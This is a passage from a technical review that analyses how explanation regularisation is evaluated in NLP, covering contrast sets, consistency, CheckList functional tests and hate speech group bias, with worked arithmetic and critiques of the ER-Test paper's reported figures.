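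Gardner and colleagues argued more generally that automatically editing an example so that its correct label changes mostly requires a model that can already do the task. They suggested leaving those edits to people and automating easier ones, such as paraphrases.

That objection is much weaker for simple tasks now that language models can easily rewrite a review to reverse its verdict. But someone still has to check the labels, and a second language model used for checking may make the same mistakes as the first. Language models also repeat patterns when they write, and such patterns give away the labels in NLI data they generated. A model that is only tested on a contrast set cannot learn these patterns from it, but repetitive edits would test only a few of the ways an example can change. The patterns matter more if researchers also train on the edited examples, as Li and colleagues did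 with theirs.

### What consistency adds to accuracy

Suppose that every original has exactly one edited partner. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on the originals, *c* its accuracy on the edited versions, *b* the share of pairs in which both answers are right, and *w* the share in which both are wrong. Adding *a* and *c* counts the pairs with two right answers twice, so the share of pairs with at least one right answer is *a* + *c* − *b*. It is also 1 − *w*. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

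consistency = *b* = *a* + *c* − 1 + *w*

Two models with the same accuracies can have quite different consistencies. Suppose both get 80% of the originals and 70% of the edited versions right. If the first model never gets both members of a pair wrong, its consistency is 50%. If the second also gets the edited version wrong whenever it gets the original wrong, *w* is 20% and its consistency is 70%.

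The gap between these extremes equals one minus the higher of the two accuracies, so it shrinks as that accuracy rises. For example, a model that gets 90% of the originals and 85% of the edited versions right must have a consistency between 75% and 85%.

For sentiment, *w* is simple to interpret because there are only two labels and the edit switches the correct one. If the model gets exactly one member of a pair right, it must have given both the same label. If it gets both wrong, it called the positive review negative and the negative one positive, which a model that has learned anything about sentiment should rarely do.

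The parsing result shows that consistency can reveal a problem that is harder to see from the accuracies alone. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the "with" phrase belongs to "talks". In "They demanded talks with great urgency", it belongs to "demanded". If the parser's mistakes on the two versions were unrelated, its accuracies of 64.7% and 46.0% would give a consistency of about 30%, but the actual figure is 17.3%. By the formula, the parser got both versions wrong in 6.6% of pairs and exactly one right in 76%. Gardner and colleagues conclude that the parser almost always gives the same answer for a given combination of verb, noun and preposition, even when the rest of the phrase changes.

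By the same formula, their IMDb accuracies of 93.8% and 84.2% imply a consistency of at least 78.0%, but they report 77.8%. Rounding cannot explain the difference, so the three figures can't all come from the same predictions on the same reviews. The error is too small to affect their conclusions.

The formula no longer holds when originals have several edited versions, and consistency falls because the model must get more examples right in each set. A model with an independent 80% chance of getting each member right would have a consistency of 64% on pairs but only 26% on sets of six. BoolQ, one of the ten datasets, has 339 edited examples for 70 originals. It makes sense to compare the consistency of two models on the same contrast sets, but not to compare consistency across datasets.

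### ER on edited film reviews

Joshi and colleagues tested their ER models and the baseline on the IMDb contrast sets. Gardner and colleagues list 488 edited reviews in 488 sets, so each original has one edited version and the formula applies. ER-Test's percentages are also consistent with 488 originals. Three seeds give 1,464 answers on the originals, and the baseline's score of 88.39% corresponds to 1,294 correct answers.

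In the table, the last two columns are calculated from the first three.

| Training | Original | Edited | Consistency | Same label for both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.39 | 85.11 | 73.90 | 25.70 | 0.40 |
| Input times gradient, absolute error | 91.12 | 89.82 | 81.48 | 17.98 | 0.54 |
| Input times gradient, squared error | 88.11 | 86.07 | 78.07 | 18.04 | 3.89 |
| Input times gradient, order loss | 86.00 | 83.40 | 69.74 | 29.92 | 0.34 |
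| Attention, absolute error | 91.46 | 89.41 | 81.28 | 18.31 | 0.41 |
| Attention, order loss | 91.70 | 89.34 | 81.56 | 17.92 | 0.52 |
| Learned extractor, cross-entropy | 67.83 | 61.34 | 29.30 | 70.57 | 0.13 |

The baseline gave both versions the same label in about a quarter of the pairs. With input times gradient and absolute error, this fell to 18%, and consistency rose by 7.58 points, much more than any gain on SST, the training dataset. Almost all of this rise is the sum of the accuracy gains, 2.73 points on the original reviews and 4.71 on the edited ones, or 7.44 in total. The remaining 0.14 points come from a change in the share of pairs with both labels wrong. Consistency therefore adds almost no information beyond the two accuracies.

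The ranking of methods was similar to that on unseen datasets. All six attention variants beat the baseline, with consistencies between 78% and 82%. Order loss again worked well with attention and badly with input times gradient. The learned extractor mostly did worse than the baseline, and its results with cross-entropy had a standard deviation of 33 points across seeds.

The table's figure of 3.89% for the share of pairs with both predictions wrong under input times gradient with squared error is probably a mistake. For the baseline and the other seventeen ER variants, this share is between 0.1% and 0.6%, or at most three of the 488 pairs. If this variant were like the others, its consistency would be about 74.6%, hardly better than the baseline, instead of the reported 78.07%.

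### How much of the gain is about the edits?

These models trained on SST, so the original IMDb reviews are already out-of-distribution for them, and the gain of 2.73 points on the originals is another result on an unseen dataset. The new evidence from the contrast sets is the extra gain on the edited reviews, which is 4.71 − 2.73 = 1.98 points, or about ten reviews out of 488. For attention with absolute error, the extra gain is 1.23 points, or six reviews. The baseline's accuracy on the edited reviews had a standard deviation of 2.72 points across seeds, so neither figure is strong evidence that ER makes models more sensitive to small changes in meaning.

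ER-Test may overstate even the gain on the original reviews, because its baseline seems to have been unusually weak. In the fifteen-seed repeat by Ferreira and colleagues, the baseline scored almost three points higher on IMDb reviews, and input times gradient barely improved on it. However, they measured macro F1 and may have used different reviews.

Another problem is that these contrast sets can reveal only some of the shortcuts used by a model trained on SST. Gardner and colleagues edit examples from the test set of the dataset on which the model was trained. A small edit keeps most of the patterns that the model could have learned as shortcuts, but changes the correct label, so the shortcuts now lead to the wrong answer. A model trained on SST has had no chance to learn shortcuts specific to IMDb, so the edits can only reveal shortcuts that work in both datasets.

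The scores fit this account. BERT, trained on IMDb reviews, classified 93.8% of the original reviews and 84.2% of the edited ones correctly. ER-Test's baseline, trained on SST, scored 88.4% and 85.1%. The IMDb-trained model was thus about five points better on the originals but no better on the edited reviews, as one would expect if some of what it learned from IMDb was shortcuts. This is only suggestive, because the two models have different architectures. If the account is right, ER had few IMDb shortcuts to remove from the SST-trained model.

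The 2022 version of ER-Test reported the drop from original to edited accuracy instead of consistency, and treated a larger drop as a sign of shortcuts. This drop can mislead, because a model that guesses has no drop. With input times gradient and order loss, the drop is 2.60 points, compared with 3.28 for the baseline, even though the baseline is more accurate on both the original and the edited reviews.

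### Natural language inference

For NLI, Joshi and colleagues used contrast sets that Li and colleagues generated with LIT. The next table gives the scores for the baseline and seven ER variants. The last column repeats each model's macro F1 on MNLI from the unseen dataset tests.

| Training | Original | Edited | Consistency | MNLI macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 46.15 | 43.73 | 16.84 | 46.15 |
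| Input times gradient, squared error | 54.23 | 51.95 | 16.37 | 54.23 |
| Input times gradient, absolute error | 52.41 | 52.02 | 17.48 | 52.41 |
| Input times gradient, order loss | 55.26 | 52.78 | 16.20 | 55.26 |
| Input times gradient, KL divergence | 52.39 | 45.07 | 14.91 | 46.57 |
| Attention, squared error | 50.56 | 56.42 | 18.87 | 48.60 |
| Attention, Huber loss | 50.46 | 55.46 | 19.29 | 50.32 |
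| Learned extractor, squared error | 46.21 | 55.25 | 17.45 | 46.98 |

With input times gradient and squared error, accuracy on the edited examples rose from 43.73% to 51.95%, but consistency, the share of contrast sets in which the model gets every example right, did not change. The net gain in correct answers must therefore have come from sets in which the model still got another example wrong.

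This could happen without the model understanding the sentences any better. Suppose LIT's rules produce more edited examples with one label than with the other two. A model that predicts this label more readily will get more edited examples right, but it will also wrongly predict it for more of the originals. This remains a guess because the results are not broken down by label, but it fits the fact that all eighteen ER variants beat the baseline on the edited examples. These include the variants with the learned extractor, which mostly did no better than the baseline on MNLI. With squared error, the learned extractor even scored higher on the edited examples than every variant of input times gradient.

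ER may still have helped even though consistency stayed flat, because a set counts as consistent only if the model gets every example in it right. If an original has four edited versions, a model can improve from two correct answers to four out of five and still fail the set. Many originals may have more than one edit, since LIT applies several rules and can combine them. The formula for pairs therefore can't be used to work out how often the models got every example in a set wrong.

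The scores are also so low that consistency is not a sensitive measure of progress. A model guessing among three labels would get both members of a pair right 11% of the time, and all members of a set of three 4% of the time. The baseline scored 16.84%, with a standard deviation of 3.18 points between seeds. No ER variant improved on the baseline by that much, and the best, attention with Huber loss, scored 19.29%. As with MNLI, a better-trained baseline would make the comparison more informative.

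### Original accuracies that match another test

In the table above, the "original" score equals the MNLI macro F1 in the first four rows and for input times gradient with cross-entropy and with Huber loss. The standard deviations also match to two decimal places in all six cases. Accuracy and macro F1 are different measures and would not agree this closely six times by chance, so Joshi and colleagues most likely copied the MNLI scores into the contrast-set results.

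The overlap was already present in the July 2022 workshop version of ER-Test, which gives the same figures for the five losses it covered. All six figures are the same in the version published in December 2022 and in the 2023 revision, which labels them as accuracy. Both 2022 versions describe the contrast sets as made for MNLI, which may be why the MNLI scores seemed right to use. But a contrast set exists only for examples that the rules can transform, so even accuracy on the whole MNLI test set would not measure accuracy on those originals.

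For the remaining variants, the two scores differ, so they may be real accuracies on the originals. If so, the column mixes two measures and cannot safely be used to compare input times gradient with attention. The matching figures are the MNLI result printed twice, so they are not additional evidence that ER helps on NLI.

The copied column most affects the drop from original to edited accuracy, on which the published version based its conclusions for NLI. It reports a drop of 2.42 points for the baseline and 0.39 for input times gradient with absolute error, and presents the smaller drop as a sign of better generalisation. Each drop is a macro F1 on one set of examples minus an accuracy on another, so it does not measure how the edits affected the model. The results that do not depend on the copied column still show higher accuracy on the edited examples, with no clear gain in consistency.

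## Functional tests

In functional tests, researchers create the inputs themselves, one batch for each ability, and measure the failure rate, which is the percentage of cases that the model gets wrong. They can therefore test abilities that a contrast set would miss, since a contrast set can only probe what its original examples contain. For example, if few film reviews include a negated criticism such as "not boring", a contrast set built from them will show little about how a model handles one.

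Many functional tests for language models follow CheckList, a method and software tool that Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beyond Accuracy*. They took the idea from software engineering, where testers often check a program's outputs for chosen inputs without looking at its code.

### Abilities and types of test

CheckList is organised as a grid. Each row is an ability, such as vocabulary, negation, handling names, coping with typos or following the order of events. The columns are three types of test:

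- A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with a known correct answer.
- An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the answer unchanged.
- A directional expectation test makes an edit that should push the answer one way, or at least not the other way.

Invariance and most directional tests compare a model's answers before and after an edit, so they also work on unlabelled text. Here is one small sentiment test of each type.

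| Type | Input | Edit | The model passes if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | "The acting is not good." | none | it answers "negative" |
| Invariance | "I saw it in Leeds and the acting is superb." | "Leeds" becomes "Cardiff" | its answer stays the same |
| Directional expectation | "The acting is dreadful." | add "I hated it." | its answer does not become more positive |

A template turns one such case into many. For example, the template "The {part} {negation} {praise}." might have four words for the part (acting, plot, ending, music), three negations ("is not", "isn't", "is never") and five words of praise. The program fills in every combination, which gives 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 sentences, all negative. A model that handles "is not" but misses the other two negations gets 40 of them wrong, a failure rate of 67%. The word lists need some care, because a word like "superb" can add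 cases with doubtful labels: "The acting is not superb" may describe decent acting. To help fill the lists, the CheckList software uses RoBERTa to suggest words for a gap in a sentence, and the user sorts the suggestions into positive, negative and neutral.

Ribeiro and colleagues ignore small shifts in probability. When a model has learned only the labels "positive" and "negative", they count a positive probability between one third and two thirds as "neutral". They count an invariance failure only if the answer changes and the probability moves by more than 0.1. If changing the city lowers the probability from 0.68 to 0.64, the model passes, even though its answer changes from "positive" to "neutral". Their tests that add positive or negative phrases allow the same margin.

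### What CheckList found

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the sentiment services that Microsoft, Google and Amazon were selling in late 2019, along with BERT and RoBERTa trained on SST. The table gives failure rates for some of the tests.

| Test | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly positive or negative sentences | 4.0 | 15.0 | 2.8 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Plainly neutral sentences | 0.0 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 94.6 | 81.8 |
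| Change a location | 7.0 | 20.8 | 14.8 | 7.6 | 6.4 |
| Add a negative phrase | 0.8 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Negated criticism ("The food is not poor.") | 18.8 | 54.2 | 29.4 | 13.2 | 2.6 |
| Criticism negated at the end ("…but it wasn't.") | 100.0 | 90.4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 7.2 |
| Negated praise with other words in between | 98.4 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 30.2 |

The failures on neutral sentences are weak evidence about BERT and RoBERTa, because both were trained on only two labels. Their predictions count as "neutral" only when the positive probability is between one third and two thirds, which is rare for models trained this way. Both models did better than the commercial services on almost all the other tests.

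The negation results are the best argument for functional tests. BERT was right on 91.5% of the SST development sentences that contain a negation, yet it failed 84.8% of the constructed cases with a negation at the end. A model can classify many sentences containing "not" correctly without working out what the "not" applies to, but the constructed sentences require it to work this out.

A low failure rate is weaker evidence than a high one. The commercial services passed simple fairness tests, always labelling sentences like "I am a black woman" as neutral. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude only that the services are not unfair enough to fail tests this simple.

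Ribeiro and colleagues also studied whether CheckList helps people find faults. In a five-hour session, the team behind Microsoft's service came up with about 30 tests and ran about 20 of them. The team found many bugs it had not known about, although it already had its own benchmarks for things like negation. The study had no comparison group, and Ribeiro worked at Microsoft Research.

The second study was better controlled. Eighteen people with some experience of language models spent two hours testing a BERT model that predicts whether two questions mean the same thing. Six worked unaided, six got CheckList's list of abilities, and six got both the list and the template tools. On average, the three groups wrote 5.8, 10.2 and 13.5 tests and found 2.2, 5.5 and 6.2 bugs that they considered worth fixing. Most of the increase in bugs found came with the list of abilities. The templates mainly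 increased the number of cases per test, from 5 to 198.

### The tests in ER-Test

Joshi and colleagues sorted their functional tests into four groups, with 17 tests for sentiment and 11 for NLI:

- Vocabulary tests add or replace words, for example by adding "very" or swapping a word for its opposite.
- Robustness tests add typos, punctuation, contractions or, for sentiment, web addresses.
- Logic tests change what a sentence asserts, mostly by negating it.
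- Entity tests replace names, places or numbers.

The sentiment tests come from CheckList and are about air travel, a very different subject from the film reviews the models were trained on.

In ER-Test, all six losses with input times gradient had lower average failure rates than the baseline, and order loss had the lowest. Attention gave mixed results, and the learned extractor did worse than the baseline. Some of this conflicts with the results on unseen sentiment datasets and film review contrast sets, where attention was the most dependable method and input times gradient with order loss scored below the baseline. Joshi and colleagues still see the functional test results as broadly in line with those from the other two kinds of test.

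The individual tests are more informative than the averages. The table shows some of the failure rates for the baseline and four losses, all with input times gradient.

| Test | Baseline | Squared error | Absolute error | Cross-entropy | Order loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentiment** | | | | | |
| Add negative phrases | 22.86 | 14.80 | 20.67 | 17.40 | 16.93 |
| Add one typo | 2.60 | 2.53 | 2.60 | 3.13 | 2.00 |
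| Negative to positive | 59.73 | 59.00 | 37.47 | 63.27 | 45.87 |
| Positive to negative, with distractors | 32.20 | 35.13 | 35.00 | 19.00 | 29.13 |
| Replace names | 0.70 | 1.91 | 1.11 | 0.81 | 1.91 |
| **NLI** | | | | | |
| Add one typo | 15.88 | 10.22 | 12.33 | 9.66 | 10.77 |
| More general word in the hypothesis | 24.44 | 11.00 | 13.77 | 9.31 | 13.55 |
| Negate the hypothesis | 50.88 | 27.77 | 9.77 | 41.33 | 18.44 |
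| Negate the premise | 99.88 | 98.54 | 91.69 | 98.65 | 99.88 |
| Replace an entity in the hypothesis | 77.21 | 88.88 | 79.91 | 85.18 | 96.40 |

Absolute error gives the largest gain among the sentiment tests in the table, cutting failures on negative-to-positive edits from 59.73% to 37.47%. But it does slightly worse than the baseline on positive-to-negative edits with distractors (irrelevant words in between), where we would also expect an improvement if the model had become better at negation. Cross-entropy shows the opposite pattern, doing much better than the baseline on the second test and slightly worse on the first. Some of these changes may reflect a shift in which answer the model favours, because a model that merely leans more towards "positive" would fail the first test less often and the second more often.

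The 22-point drop could also be due to chance. It is between two and three standard errors, and it is one of the two largest drops among about a hundred comparisons between a loss and the baseline. ER-Test also reports a second set of results for the same method, from a comparison in which about 7% of the training examples had no rationale. The failure rate on negative-to-positive edits was 41.60% there, which is still well below the baseline, but the standard deviation between seeds was 21 points.

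Some gains are more consistent on NLI. All five losses that Joshi and colleagues list lowered the failure rate for typos, added punctuation and more general words (such as "animal" for "dog"). But the baseline is the same weak model that scored 46 on MNLI, so it had plenty of room to improve.

The negation results for NLI may even reflect a shortcut. SNLI's contradictions often have a "not" in the hypothesis. People explaining such a label would naturally mark that word, and ER would then teach the model to rely on it. That would help on tests that negate the hypothesis, where absolute error cuts failures from 51% to 10%, but not on tests that negate the premise, where every model fails between 92% and 100% of the time.

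A failure rate near 100% can also mean that the expected answer is wrong. For example, the premise "A dog is running" entails the hypothesis "An animal is running". If the premise is negated to "A dog is not running", the hypothesis may or may not be true, so the correct label is "neutral". A test that automatically labels the new pair "contradiction" would count the correct answer as a failure.

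The entity test for NLI raises a similar doubt. Joshi and colleagues describe entity tests as edits that should not affect the meaning. That is reasonable when replacing the city in an airline tweet, but replacing an entity in the hypothesis alone usually affects whether the hypothesis follows from the premise. Models trained with each of the listed losses failed this test more often than the baseline, with failure rates of 80% to 96% compared with 77%, but the baseline's standard deviation was almost 40 points, so the increase may not be real.

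### How scaling distorts the averages

Failure rates differ widely from test to test, so Joshi and colleagues rescale them before averaging. For each test,

scaled failure rate = (model's rate − lowest rate) / (highest rate − lowest rate)

Min-max scaling gives the best model on each test a 0 and the worst a 1, however close their results are. This keeps a few hard tests from dominating the average, but it inflates trivial differences.

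On name replacement, the seven sentiment models in ER-Test's detailed results range from 0.70% for the baseline to 1.91% for squared error and order loss. This 1.21-point gap spans the whole scale from 0 to 1. The percentages fit a test of 331 sentences, so the gap amounts to four sentences per run. On negative-to-positive edits, the baseline is 22 points worse than absolute error, or about 111 sentences out of 500, but this difference counts as only 0.86, less than the four-sentence gap on name replacement.

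The next table shows averages over the 17 sentiment tests for these seven models, with and without scaling. All six ER variants use input times gradient. These averages may differ from the published ones, which may be scaled over more models.

| Training | Scaled average | Average failure rate (%) | The same without "add reducers" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.70 | 10.6 | 9.8 |
| Squared error | 0.42 | 10.6 | 9.0 |
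| Absolute error | 0.49 | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| Huber loss | 0.67 | 10.6 | 10.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.52 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Order loss | 0.45 | 7.8 | 8.2 |
| KL divergence | 0.55 | 8.6 | 8.8 |

Squared error has the best scaled average, far ahead of the baseline, but without scaling both average 10.6%. Squared error's scaled score comes mostly from tests where all the models are within a few points of each other.

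Scaled averages also depend on which other models are in the comparison. Leaving out the cross-entropy model changes the lowest and highest rates on three tests. Order loss then moves ahead of squared error, with 0.43 against 0.44, although neither model's answers have changed.

The last column leaves out a test that adds "reducers", words such as "somewhat" that should not make a model more confident. Its results varied widely between seeds. With squared error, the failure rate averaged 35.00% over three seeds with a standard deviation of 46.01 points, which fits rates of 0%, 5% and 100%. The KL divergence figures fit two runs with no failures and one with a failure rate of one in six. This variation suggests that very few sentences counted towards the score. Yet the test accounts for almost half of order loss's lead over the baseline in the unscaled average.

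It would be better to report the plain failure rate on every test, with the number of cases and the spread between seeds, so readers can see that name replacement is close to solved and negation is not. If a single figure is needed, an unscaled average over tests chosen in advance is easier to interpret. One weakness is that four hard tests make up more than three quarters of the baseline's total, though these are the tests where the model makes most of its mistakes.

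### Passing without the ability

Some tests are nearly impossible for a very confident model to fail. One kind checks that a sentiment model does not become more confident when a word like "somewhat" is added. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2023), in *Cross-functional Analysis of Generalization in Behavioral Learning*, found that a BERT sentiment model had an average confidence of 0.97 on CheckList's cases. At that level, confidence can rise by only 0.03, so the model cannot fail a test that allows a margin of 0.1. They also object that these tests treat confidence as a measure of sentiment strength, even though a model can be quite sure that a review is mildly positive.

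Invariance tests have a different loophole, because a model that labels everything "positive" never changes its answer and so passes them all. When Luz de Araujo and Roth trained a model on invariance and directional tests alone, it learned a very similar solution. It labelled 95% of SST's test sentences negative, although only 47% were, and fewer than 1% of the minimum functionality cases negative, although 43% were. In ER-Test, the robustness and entity groups for sentiment consist of edits that should not change the answer, so a lower failure rate there can simply mean that the model is less sensitive to its input.

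### Training on the tests

If a model fails many of the test cases, training it on similar ones may not fix the problem, because the cases come from templates. All 60 sentences from the template above are negative and have the form "The … is not …". A model trained on half of them can learn to label this form as negative and get the other half right without learning how negation works. Such a model will also label "The acting is not bad" as negative.

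To measure this, Luz de Araujo and Roth trained BERT models on CheckList's cases for three tasks: sentiment analysis, recognising duplicate questions, and finding the answer to a question in a passage. In the easiest condition, they trained the model on some cases from every test and evaluated it on new cases from the same tests. In the other conditions, they held out one whole test at a time, all tests for one ability, or all tests of one type, such as invariance tests.

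The combined measure is the harmonic mean of the average pass rate and the score on ordinary test data, so it is low if either is low. For sentiment, the model trained only on ordinary data scored 91.74% on SST and 72.94 on the combined measure, which implies that it passed about 60% of the CheckList cases. The table compares models trained only on ordinary data with the average over 24 ways of adding CheckList cases to the training.

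| Task | Ordinary training only | Held-back test | Held-back ability | Held-back type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 72.94 | 85.97 | 78.15 | 69.54 |
| Duplicate questions | 74.70 | 75.04 | 72.22 | 71.55 |
| Finding answers | 67.58 | 49.23 | 46.66 | 43.46 |

Every way of training on the test cases gave a higher score on new cases from familiar tests than on any of the three held-back measures, so looking only at familiar tests would overestimate what the model had learned. In sentiment analysis, some of the learning carried over to tests and abilities the model had not seen. Training brought little or no benefit on average in detecting duplicate questions. It did serious harm in question answering, partly because some models gave useless answers to ordinary questions, such as the first word of the passage or a full stop.

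Two of the duplicate-question tests use templates that are identical except for the verb but require opposite answers. "Is Natalie dating Sophia?" means the same as "Is Sophia dating Natalie?", but "Is Matthew lying to Nicole?" does not mean the same as "Is Nicole lying to Matthew?". A model trained on only one of these tests can learn to give the same answer to every pair of this form, and it will then get every pair in the other test wrong.

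Models trained on ordinary data and then on CheckList cases alone averaged 67.5 on the three ordinary test sets, compared with 89.2 for models not trained on the cases. Mixing ordinary data with the cases in the second stage raised the average to 88.0. Even so, Luz de Araujo and Roth advise against training on functional tests for now.

Models that follow instructions can also be given written rules for the tests in their prompt. In *Functionality learning through specification instructions* (2023), Luz de Araujo and Roth wrote a rule for each test in the CheckList tasks and in HateCheck, a set of functional tests for hate speech detection. One rule was "typos in the question are irrelevant to the answer". Models with up to 780 million parameters did worse on average with the rules, and models with 3 billion or more did better. The larger models also improved on some tests whose own rule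 was missing from the prompt. Because the model isn't trained on the test cases, it has much less opportunity to learn their templates.

### Generating tests automatically

*AutoTestForge* (Xing, Ma and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that writing five to seven templates by hand, enough to cover one or two abilities, takes an hour. Its system has a language model write the templates and the word lists. A program fills them in and expands the results with synonyms, mentions of social groups, typos and deliberate attacks. Five existing classifiers then vote on each case. The system discards a case as too easy if all five agree with the intended label, and has a language model rewrite it if half or fewer do.

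The resulting cases had an average failure rate of 30.9% on four sentiment models, compared with 16.0% for CheckList. The filter raises the failure rate automatically, although Xing and colleagues treat the higher rate as better error detection. Suppose five classifiers each get 10% of 1,000 cases wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. All five are right on about 590 cases, which the filter discards. Each classifier's 100 mistakes now fall among the remaining 410 cases, so its failure rate rises from 10% to 24% although it has made no new mistakes. This applies directly to the experiment because two of the four models tested were also among the five that voted.

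The expansion also damages the text. Xing and colleagues scored the cases with an automatic quality classifier. When a language model had written both the descriptions and the templates, the share of low-quality cases rose from under 1% before the expansion to 32% after it. Replacing words can also change the correct label. Xing and colleagues mention "delicious food" becoming "acceptable food", which a model could reasonably stop labelling "positive".

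The same problem makes their results on larger models hard to interpret. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, failed only 2.2% of the sentiment cases from hand-written templates, so we can learn little more about such models from simple tests of this kind. After the automatic expansion, its failure rate was 37.4%. Some of those failures may be real weaknesses, but we can't tell how many unless people check the labels.

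Other recent work moves further from CheckList's format. *Test It Before You Trust It* (Racharak and colleagues, 2025) applies software testing to models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. *AutoChecklist* (2026) is a library that uses one language model to write a list of criteria and another to score a model's free text against them. CheckList instead checks a model's answers to inputs built to probe one ability.

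## Hate speech detection, where rationales mark the words to ignore

Rationales in sentiment analysis and NLI mark the words a model should rely on, but in hate speech detection researchers have often used them to mark words the model should stop treating as evidence. These are names of groups, such as "Muslim", "gay" and "black". Hate speech is a favourable case for ER because, as in the image experiment with grey patches, the researchers know the shortcut in advance and can mark it with a program.

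Classifiers learn to treat group names as signs of hate because of how researchers collect the data. Hate speech is rare, so researchers search for posts by keyword or take them from forums where it is common, and group names appear in many of the hateful posts they collect. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained an ordinary classifier that gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" only 8.5%. Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, found that BERT flagged a New York Times sentence merely for discussing ethnic hatred among black Africans.

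### Measuring the gap between groups

A false positive is a harmless post that the model flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags. ER-Test measures group bias with the false positive rate difference, which it takes from *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020):

false positive rate difference = the sum over all groups of |the group's false positive rate − the overall false positive rate|

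Suppose a test set has 1,000 harmless posts, of which 100 mention Muslims, 100 mention gay people and 800 mention neither. A model flags 30 of the posts about Muslims, 20 of those about gay people and 40 of the rest. The two groups' rates are 30% and 20%, and the overall rate is 90 out of 1,000, or 9%. The difference is the sum of the gaps between each group's rate and the overall rate, which is 0.21 + 0.11 = 0.32.

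Because the measure is a sum, it tends to grow with the number of groups and can exceed 1. It also shrinks when a model flags fewer posts of every kind. If the model in the example flagged half as many posts of each kind, the difference would fall to 0.16, although the rate for posts about Muslims would still be more than three times the overall rate. A model that flags nothing scores a perfect 0, so the measure means little without a figure for how much hate the model catches.

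### Penalising the names

Liu and Avci trained a small convolutional network on about 96,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, of which 9.7% were toxic. Their attribution method, integrated gradients, moves in small steps from a blank input to the real one and adds up the gradients along the way. The explanation loss is the sum of the squared attributions of the listed names. It leaves out all other words, so it doesn't restrict how the model uses them. After this training, the model gave both "I am gay" and "I am straight" a toxicity probability of about 14%.

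They also tested the models on template sentences such as "Being ___ is wonderful" and "I hate ___", filled with different group names. In the table, AUC is the chance that a model scores a random toxic sentence above a random harmless one. The last two columns give the summed gaps between groups in false positives and false negatives (toxic sentences the model misses).

| Training | F1, Wikipedia | AUC, templates | False positive gap | False negative gap |
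|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.728 | 0.885 | 2.77 | 3.51 |
| All names replaced by one symbol | 0.607 | 0.930 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Names penalised | 0.752 | 0.952 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Replacing the names closes both gaps, because "I am gay" and "I am straight" become the same input. But it discards information, and F1 on the Wikipedia comments falls by 12 points. The penalty nearly closes the gaps without that drop, but training takes 30 minutes instead of one.

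Hate speech depends on whom a post attacks, so a model should not ignore group names entirely. "I hate immigrants" is hateful, but "I hate cauliflower" is not. Kennedy and colleagues tried to allow for this with their attribution method, called sampling and occlusion. To score "immigrants", the method blanks out the word and measures how far the hate score falls. It repeats this with the neighbouring words replaced by words sampled from a language model, then averages the results. The training penalty is the square of this average, so a model can avoid it by giving "immigrants" no weight of its own while still reacting to the combination with "hate".

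They trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a high rate of hate speech, and separately on sentences from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The penalty covered 25 names for Gab and 10 for Stormfront. To measure false positives, they collected New York Times texts containing these names and assumed that none were hateful. The table gives averages over ten runs, and α is the weight of the penalty.

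| Training | Gab, F1 | News, % correct | Stormfront, F1 | News, % correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 67.9 | 77.8 | 55.4 | 92.3 |
| Names deleted | 63.4 | 89.8 | 54.6 | 92.5 |
| Names penalised, α = 0.1 | 69.5 | 83.2 | 55.6 | 93.9 |
| Names penalised, α = 1 | 66.7 | 90.1 | 55.0 | 95.4 |

The stronger penalty cut the Gab-trained model's false positive rate on news from 22% to 10%, far more than chance variation between runs would explain. The model's F1 on Gab barely changed.

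The model with the stronger penalty flagged less than the baseline in the newspaper but more on Gab, as one would hope from a model that pays more attention to context. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged about 400 of the 1,586 Gab test posts, compared with about 355 for the baseline, and it caught slightly more of the hateful ones (69.4% against 66.8%). Its result on the news texts therefore didn't come from flagging less of everything. This is some of the best evidence for ER on unfamiliar text. The main limitation is that every news text contains one of the penalised names, so the test doesn't show how the model treats groups that the list leaves out.

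### ER-Test's weaker results

Joshi and colleagues trained models on Stormfront and tested them on the Gab posts and on HatEval, a set of tweets about immigrants and women. They used input times gradient as the attribution method and ran three seeds. "Gap" is the false positive rate difference.

| Training | Stormfront accuracy | Gap | HatEval accuracy | Gap | Gab accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
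| Baseline | 89.50 | 1.11 | 63.68 | 1.64 | 89.43 | 1.09 |
| Squared error | 89.46 | 2.18 | 64.30 | 1.99 | 88.19 | 1.50 |
| Absolute error | 89.59 | 1.39 | 63.30 | 1.80 | 88.07 | 1.43 |
| Huber loss | 89.50 | 1.90 | 64.85 | 2.11 | 87.77 | 1.84 |
| Cross-entropy | 89.42 | 1.87 | 63.54 | 1.87 | 88.99 | 1.36 |
| Order loss | 89.21 | 0.56 | 64.46 | 0.92 | 92.84 | 0.59 |

Four of the five losses left accuracy about level and widened the gap on all three datasets, the opposite of what Kennedy and colleagues found. Only order loss narrowed it. (The cross-entropy row has the same gap and the same standard deviation for Stormfront and HatEval, so one of the two entries is probably a copying error.)

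The way ER-Test turns the word list into rationales may explain this. It gives group names a target of 0 and every other word a target of 1, so most of the losses also push up the scores of words like "the". The scaling is a more serious problem. ER-Test multiplies scores by 100 and then applies a sigmoid, so a word that contributes nothing to the correct label scores 0.5. A target of 0 therefore trains the model to treat a group name as strong evidence against the correct label, when the aim was for the name to have no influence.

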